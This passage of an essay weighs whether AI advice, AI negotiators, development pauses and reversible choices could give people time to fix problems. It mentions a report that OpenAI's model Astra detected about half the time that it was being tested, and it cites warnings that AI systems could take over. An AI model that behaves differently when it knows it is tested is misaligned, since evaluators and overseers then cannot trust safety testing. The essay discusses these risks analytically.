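The result also depends on how the years are divided between the steps. Scientists were still learning after 1974, and Farman and his colleagues reported the ozone hole only in 1985. If those 11 years count as time to understand, AI would cut the first two steps from 51 years to about five. Agreement would take the remaining two years, for a total delay of about seven. On this reading, governments were mostly waiting for evidence and would have acted sooner if it had been better. The truth is probably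 somewhere in between, because the United States acted against CFCs in aerosols in the late 1970s, before anyone had reported the hole.

### Software flaws found and fixed

In software security, AI has already made finding problems much faster than fixing them. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source groups access to Mythos so they can find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself. It publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November 2026.

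| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| The software's maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without outside review, so not every report went through every stage. Even so, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight reported flaws.

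VulnCheck, a security company, counted even fewer fixes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 more that maintainers had received but not fixed. Since VulnCheck's previous analysis in September, Anthropic had added 4,613 entries to the ledger and marked 15 as fixed.

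Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains why the two totals differ. Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, while VulnCheck counted only flaws with the narrower status in the ledger. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, which may explain its harsh tone. By either count, most of the reported flaws were still open.

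People are the bottleneck at two points. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step", and it has confirmed some flaws that it has not had the capacity to report. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to check each report. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*.

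Finding more flaws may not help such a project if its maintainers can't keep up with the reports they already get. If they receive ten valid reports a month and can fix two, 96 will be waiting after a year. If AI doubles the number of reports, 216 will be waiting, and the maintainers will still have fixed only 24. They might use the longer list to pick the 24 worst flaws, but they would need reliable ratings to do so. In one analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

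Organisations with more engineers have done better. With Mythos's help, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a previous version. AI can also write repairs, so fixing may speed up too. Techzine reports that Anthropic's Claude Security helped patch over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. But software is a favourable case, because engineers can test a repair by running it and hardly anyone wants the flaw to stay, whereas a ban on a profitable chemical has opponents.

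### The talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Countries have discussed them at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026, after 13 years of talks, they agreed to spend two more years working out a possible accord but did not commit to making it binding, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy", said Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer. The CFC negotiators also took about 13 years to get from a warning to an agreed limit.

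Most of the delay has causes other than a lack of information. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that by May 2025 more than 120 countries supported negotiating a treaty. But the Geneva meetings decide by consensus, so one country can stop a proposal that all the others accept. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as military powers that have invested in these weapons and repeatedly blocked negotiations.

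An AI forecast could even make a government more reluctant to give up autonomous drones, if the forecast was that they would win its next war. Advice would help more if it showed that every country would be worse off once its rivals had the same drones, but each country would still want assurance that the others would give theirs up.

The delay may make a ban harder. Activists say armed forces in a few conflicts have already used drones that can strike on their own, though not yet widely. As Collingridge would have predicted, countries will know more about the effects once such drones are common, but by then their armies will depend on them.

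Supporters of a treaty could leave the Geneva forum and negotiate among themselves. They would probably agree on a text sooner, but the countries that build most of the weapons might not sign it.

### How officials use AI advice

Governments already use AI to get through large amounts of reading. *Governments Are Using AI to Draft Legislation* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how British officials used an in-house tool called Consult to review evidence for a reform of the water industry. By the government's figures, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. The whole job took about 24 hours, whereas reading every response by hand would take over 800 hours at a minute each.

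These figures measure time spent on reading, not whether the reform came sooner or was better. The government also estimates that such tools could save 75,000 days of analysis a year. *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called in May 2026 for more robust evidence behind such claims. The institute warned that a single estimate can contribute to decisions to spend billions.

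Sorting letters from the public is also very different from advising a minister. Distrust is one reason officials might reject advice from AI. In *GenAI*, Burlacu reports an experiment in which 813 Italian policymakers chose between summaries of research that differed in cost, delivery time and who had produced them. They strongly disliked summaries made by AI alone, even when these were cheaper and faster. But they preferred AI summaries that experts had reviewed to those written entirely by experts, and they accepted AI more readily when told that the model had been validated for this task. These choices were hypothetical, and an official in a crisis might take whatever was available. If officials have the same preference in practice, though, AI's advice will reach them only as fast as experts can review it.

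Officials may also lack access to the best systems. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that US and UK civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Procurement and privacy rules exist for good reasons, since a careless official could send state secrets to a private company. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments arrange secure access to future models and train their staff before an emergency.

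Leaders may favor advice they like. They can already consult impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for loyalty, personal acquaintance or shared ideology. They could choose AI systems for the same reasons.

One experiment gives some grounds for optimism that AI's help would change decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) studied 1,500 people making 30 kinds of decision. On average, AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings, contrary to what most of the experts surveyed beforehand had predicted. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect, but participants did not prefer the more sycophantic advice.

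Myra Cheng and colleagues had found the opposite preference when people discussed personal conflicts with an AI. People may welcome correction about an investment more than correction about their own behaviour. For a politician who has spent years campaigning for a policy, being corrected about it is probably more like being corrected about their behaviour. The politician would also lose more by changing course than a participant in an experiment would.

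Vested interests are harder for an adviser to overcome. A minister could withhold an AI forecast as easily as the US Department of Commerce withheld its report on alternatives to leaded petrol in 1925. In *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, Pereira and Zelizer (2026) surveyed 3,521 local politicians about evidence in general, not AI. The main obstacles they identified to using evidence were politicians' limited knowledge of how to judge and apply it, and their political incentives.

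Pereira and Zelizer also ran a trial with about 150 local politicians in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Some took a two-hour course on using evidence, and others took a two-hour course on citizens' assemblies. The evidence course improved statistical literacy and made politicians willing to pay more for evidence, but political constraints still affected how they used it. An AI tutor might teach such a course cheaply to every official in a country. The tutor could not change what voters or donors reward, though publishing the AI's advice would at least let voters and donors see when a minister had rejected it.

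Officials may also rely on AI too readily. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, suggests that chatbots could help ministers question their officials more effectively, but could also leave ministers attached to superficial arguments. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes how, when an official asks a chatbot to summarise a policy area, the chatbot determines what the summary includes. The minister who reads it may not know that a chatbot was involved. AI could therefore influence many small, unexamined decisions while leaders ignore its advice on the few large ones.

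### Using AI to reach agreement sooner

AI might also speed up agreement directly, which would have made the greatest difference in the CFC example. One proposal is to use AI negotiators. Suppose two rival countries are negotiating a cap on armed drones. The first would accept any cap of 3,000 or more, and the second any cap of 5,000 or less, so any number from 3,000 to 5,000 would suit both. But neither wants to reveal its limit, because the other would then push for that number. So the first demands 8,000, the second offers 1,000, and the talks drag on.

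MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest giving each country an AI delegate with access to its secrets. The delegates would negotiate in private, announce only the agreed terms, such as a numerical cap, and delete everything else. In Forethought's sketches, similar systems find complicated bargains in minutes, with a neutral AI mediating between the parties.

The countries would still have an incentive to lie to their own delegates. The first country might get a better deal by claiming that it needed at least 4,500, but if both countries exaggerated, the delegates could miss a deal that both would have accepted. If the first country insisted on at least 6,000, no number would suit both sides, and the delegates could only report sooner that the talks had failed. They might then look for a wider bargain, such as better trade terms for the first country in return for a lower cap. AI could be most useful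 here, because human diplomats have time to examine only a few such combinations.

Other agreements fail because nobody can check whether the parties are keeping them. Countries often refuse inspections for fear that foreign inspectors will learn how their weapons work. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose AI inspectors that would examine a site and reveal only whether it complied with the treaty. Each country would first need to be confident that the inspector was accurate, did not secretly favor the other side, and could not leak what it saw. Autonomous weapons would be especially difficult to inspect, since an army might turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one by changing its software after the inspection.

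These are proposals, and the available evidence comes from much easier settings. The Habermas Machine helped small groups of people find statements they liked, but the participants did not control armies and gave up nothing by agreeing. Speed also has a drawback when the disagreement is moral. If a parliament needs a year of argument to discover what its members think about digital minds, an AI that produces an acceptable compromise in an afternoon may end the debate before they have found out.

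Governments could also agree in advance on how to respond to an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest choosing a clear sign that one has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. AI systems could watch for the sign, and governments would then need to agree only on whether it had appeared. Even that can be contentious. METR and Anthropic, for example, disagreed over whether Anthropic's July models might have crossed the company's threshold for dangerous acceleration.

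## Could slower development or reversible choices give people enough time?

AI assistance is supposed to help people notice, understand and settle problems sooner. People could also give themselves more time to correct problems by slowing AI development, changing the order in which inventions arrive, or delaying irreversible choices. These measures partly conflict with AI assistance, since a country that stops building better models goes without better AI advisers. But they would give people more time to use the advisers they already have.

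### Six weeks or three days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers it learns in training, from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

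Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into making AI more capable. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that researchers may still use the model for security, alignment and safety work during that time, once the company has cleared it for internal use. Safety researchers would therefore have the best tools two weeks before their colleagues. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

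Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

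Both figures can be right, because Amodei was comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous AI will arrive. Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, and the company loses only the extra help the new model would have given. Suppose, with an invented number, that the new model would make research 7 per cent faster. Work that takes 42 days with the old model would then take about 39 days with the new one:

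*42 − 42 ÷ 1.07 ≈ 3 days*

If the delayed model turned out to be the dangerous one, the delay would matter more, but it might still give people less than six extra weeks, because researchers can keep finding better training methods in the meantime and use them all when the run starts. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call such unused progress an "overhang". They were discussing a different limit, proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, but note that almost every plan for slowing AI creates some overhang.

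A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model. The table gives Lifland's median estimates, which are all very uncertain.

| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI research accelerates | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
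| 60–90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |

The estimate for the longest wait assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small model improvement, which Lifland considers generous.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a company has given up by pausing. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, one person asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably speak out if the company were deceiving people about such a public promise.

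### The case for a longer pause

Even the largest of these estimates is short compared with the 13 years governments took to agree on the Montreal Protocol. Lifland argues that making the risks of superintelligence very small would take many years of slower development, and that no country can manage this alone. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. The group's *Plan A* would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

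Companies have strong reasons not to slow down on their own, because a company that waits longer risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. Testers found that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence that it was safe. They told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

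That pause ended before the testers had an answer. A pause could instead last until developers met some condition. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But a condition for values is much harder to write, because nobody has a test for whether people have understood what they owe to digital minds, whereas developers can at least test whether a model obeys instructions. A delay until 2040 would also give people only about a seventh of the hundred years of reflection that Dai thought they would need, unless AI helped them think faster.

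US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further, with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A later Congress could repeal such a law, but people might be unable to get rid of a superintelligence they regretted building.

### What delay would cost

Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

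How long the United States could slow down depends partly on its lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models about seven months behind on average. Chinese companies catch up partly by learning from American models, for instance by training on their answers. Without such help, they might be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might not shrink much.

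But ChinaTalk points out that holding back a release does not slow the research inside a company. Limits on computing power or on AI's use in research would slow it, but would use up part of the lead. Going by these figures, the United States could slow down by some months on its own, which is more than many people assume but far less than the AI Futures Project wants. It may not feel free to use even those months. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

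This objection would not apply to a pause that China joined. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone who matters. If Amodei would not, his case must rest on AI's benefits and on his belief that people can build it safely, and Mowshowitz sees no explanation for that belief.

The benefits are a serious reason for haste. In Amodei's earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, so a year's delay would cost 6 million lives. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives on average than it cost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than:

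*6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.075 per cent*

This counts only people alive today. On these numbers, even a small reduction in the risk would justify the wait, so the argument depends mostly on whether a pause would reduce the risk at all. A pause could increase the risk if a less careful developer took the lead. Waiting may also do less harm than these numbers suggest, because people could keep using the models they already have. Semafor's *View* argues that current AI could drive years of innovation and growth if there were enough data centres to run it, though the article also compares *Plan A*'s picture of world leaders cooperating to a fairy tale.

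Another problem with a pause is overhang. If companies stockpile better methods and computing power during the pause, AI may improve very quickly once it ends, just when people need time to react. Larsen and colleagues accept this, but argue that a pause does more harm than good only if the later rush causes more damage than the delay prevented. Governments could also lift the limits gradually. A pause helps only if people use the time, and the US government failed to do so with leaded petrol.

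### Changing the order of inventions

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more selective approach called "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. It can work without slowing overall progress, as long as the protection arrives before the danger. For digital minds, it would mean learning how to recognise consciousness before companies build billions of systems that might have it.

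It is hard to know in advance which technologies will protect people. If officials in 1930 had looked for protective inventions to speed up, CFCs would have seemed an excellent choice, because they appeared much safer than earlier refrigerants. Scientists later found that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Research meant to protect people can also be used to harm them. To design a vaccine against a virus that does not yet exist, scientists might have to work out how to make the virus.

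People can still make reasonable guesses about a technology's risks by asking what it could do in the worst hands. Better ventilation removes many kinds of airborne germ, including ones nobody has identified, and it is hard to see how anyone could use it as a weapon. A program that finds software flaws, such as Claude Mythos Preview, is less reassuring. This test would have missed CFCs, which did their damage without anyone misusing them, so officials would also have had to ask how hard the effects would be to reverse.

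In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the American think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues combine this approach with preparation for a slowdown. They are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they want governments to decide beforehand how much automation of AI research would be dangerous. If companies crossed that threshold, governments would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

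Fist and colleagues also propose speeding up technologies that let countries verify each other's compliance with an agreement. If these worked, a long pause that is politically unrealistic today might become possible, because the countries would not have to trust each other. They warn against a new regulatory system that someone could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

None of this would tell a parliament how many votes to give a mind and its copies.

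### Leaving the largest choices open

For questions like that one, some philosophers suggest making the world safe first and answering later. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord divides humanity's task into three stages. First, people would reduce the risk of extinction or permanent collapse to a low level and keep it there. They would then spend a long time working out what kind of future is best, a period Ord and MacAskill call the "long reflection". They would commit to a particular future only after that. Ordinary life, science and politics would continue during the reflection, but people would avoid irreversible steps, such as settling distant stars under permanent rules.

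Waiting to settle space may lose little of its value. In a 2021 discussion, Christiano guessed that each year of delay would lose about a billionth of that value, so even 10,000 years would lose only a thousandth of one per cent. This estimate covers only the delay in reaching the stars, not the deaths that would result if the time spent on reflection also held up medicine. A sensible version would therefore have to let medical research continue.

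MacAskill has since proposed a broader goal, "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society can steer itself towards a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. Such a society would face little risk of catastrophe, leave room for many moral views, and make its biggest decisions carefully. A long reflection is one form it could take, but people could also keep improving their institutions and trying different ways of life without stopping for one great debate.

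Both ideas favour choices that people can reverse. A parliament that bans companies from creating digital minds can lift the ban next year. If it allows them and later decides this was a mistake, it can't undo the creation of a billion minds, and getting rid of them might be mass killing. The ban leaves more for later voters to decide, though companies and their customers would lose something and so, perhaps, would minds that might have had good lives.

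Keeping choices open may require dangerous power. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that a long reflection would need something like a strong world government to stop anyone from acting early, and that this government might never let the reflection end. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill described a similar problem, the "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in of values.

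Suppose every country agreed to create no digital minds for 50 years. Inspectors would need access to every large data centre, and somebody would need the power to shut one down against its government's wishes. If a faction had a 1 per cent chance each year of taking over this system for its own ends, the chance that it would do so at some point within the 50 years would be:

*1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39 per cent*

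The 1 per cent figure is invented, but the calculation illustrates why a safeguard that seems safe for one year may not be safe for a long reflection. People also have to weigh the danger of enforcement against the chance that, without it, somebody would make an irreversible choice during the same period.

People can reduce this danger by choosing rules that take less power to enforce. Christiano was most inclined to restrict certain kinds of binding commitment that AI might make possible, such as a promise that no later generation could cancel. Courts already do something similar when they refuse to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. They could refuse to enforce these commitments too, without inspectors in every data centre. However, this would not stop a ruler with a loyal AI army from enforcing a permanent order without the courts.

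### Separating thinking from competition

Countries may refuse to wait because they expect their rivals to use the time to get ahead. In 2021 Christiano proposed "decoupling", a way for people to deliberate slowly while competition continues. His example has two people, Alice and Bob, who could also stand for two countries.

1. Alice and Bob disagree about what to do with the future, and neither has worked out what they want. They could agree to stop competing until they have. But they would have to halt military competition and also any economic growth that might give one of them an advantage later.
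2. They let the competition go on, but each hands it over to an aligned AI system. The systems earn money, build up influence and defend their owners.
3. After a while, Alice and Bob could add so little to their systems' efforts that they would lose almost nothing by staying out. They spend the time thinking, talking and learning at a human pace, perhaps for ten years or even a generation.
4. Once they know what they want, they tell their AI systems how to use the influence they have gathered.

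If this worked, Alice would not have to adopt whatever beliefs win elections or wars, or hand her decisions to an AI before she trusted its judgement. The systems would have to be aligned, because a misaligned one would use its influence for its own ends. They would also have to shield their owners from the competition, since Alice cannot think calmly about ethics for ten years if Bob's drones are attacking her city.

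Persuasion is harder to hand over because it belongs to both activities. Alice needs to hear Bob's arguments, since he may have noticed something she missed. But Bob gains if she agrees with him, so he has a motive to filter what he tells her or play on her fears. If Alice's AI system blocked every message that might change her mind, she would learn nothing from Bob. If it let everything through, their agreement might depend on whose AI was more persuasive. Each would also have a reason to become cleverer before the other did, and so to give up the slow deliberation that decoupling was meant to protect.

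Christiano suggested, without claiming to have solved the problem, that Alice and Bob could agree early on to rules against manipulation, or deliberate apart for a long time. Separation would protect them from each other's tricks, but it would also stop them from correcting each other's mistakes, and they might be hostile when they met again. A commenter pointed out that small groups whose members trust one another could still make progress, but might not be able to convince anyone else of what they had learned.

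The competition can also finish before the deliberation does. If Alice and Bob talk for ten years while their AI systems compete at full speed, one of them may get so far ahead that they no longer want a deal, like the winner of a race to superintelligence. To prevent this, they would need to reach at least a minimal agreement quickly, but decoupling was supposed to let them take their time.

A deeper objection to decoupling is Dai's fear that people would reason worse without competitive pressure. A community that reasons badly today tends to lose money and influence to others, but under perfect decoupling it would keep its full share however badly it reasoned. Christiano acknowledged the problem and found it "scary" to remove this check. In one of his examples, a community with terrible standards of evidence reaches an insane conclusion about what to do with its resources and acts on it.

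This objection is stronger for factual beliefs than for moral ones, because competition corrects only the mistakes that make people lose. A country that is wrong about physics will build worse weapons, but one that accepts slavery may grow rich from it. Giving up a profitable wrong can even put people at a disadvantage. Still, moral judgements depend on facts, so a community that could no longer tell good evidence from bad would probably make worse moral decisions too.

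Dai also asked why people would bother to think carefully once AI systems were competing on their behalf, since much human argument is an attempt to win status and allies. People would probably still compete for friends, partners and admiration, so they would keep this motive for thinking, but it would also continue to distort their arguments.

Christiano hoped that people could keep some of the discipline of competition without its dangers. For example, countries might compete by being good places to live instead of by going to war. Governments would then have a reason to notice when their policies made people miserable, as long as those people were free to leave. This would do little for digital minds whose owners could keep them from leaving.

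Decoupling also depends on AI systems that people can safely trust with money and armies, and Christiano does not think developers are close enough to that. In 2021 he called a halt to competition "a tall order". In November 2026 he called for a pause in AI development until alignment and security were much better, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*, and warned that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.
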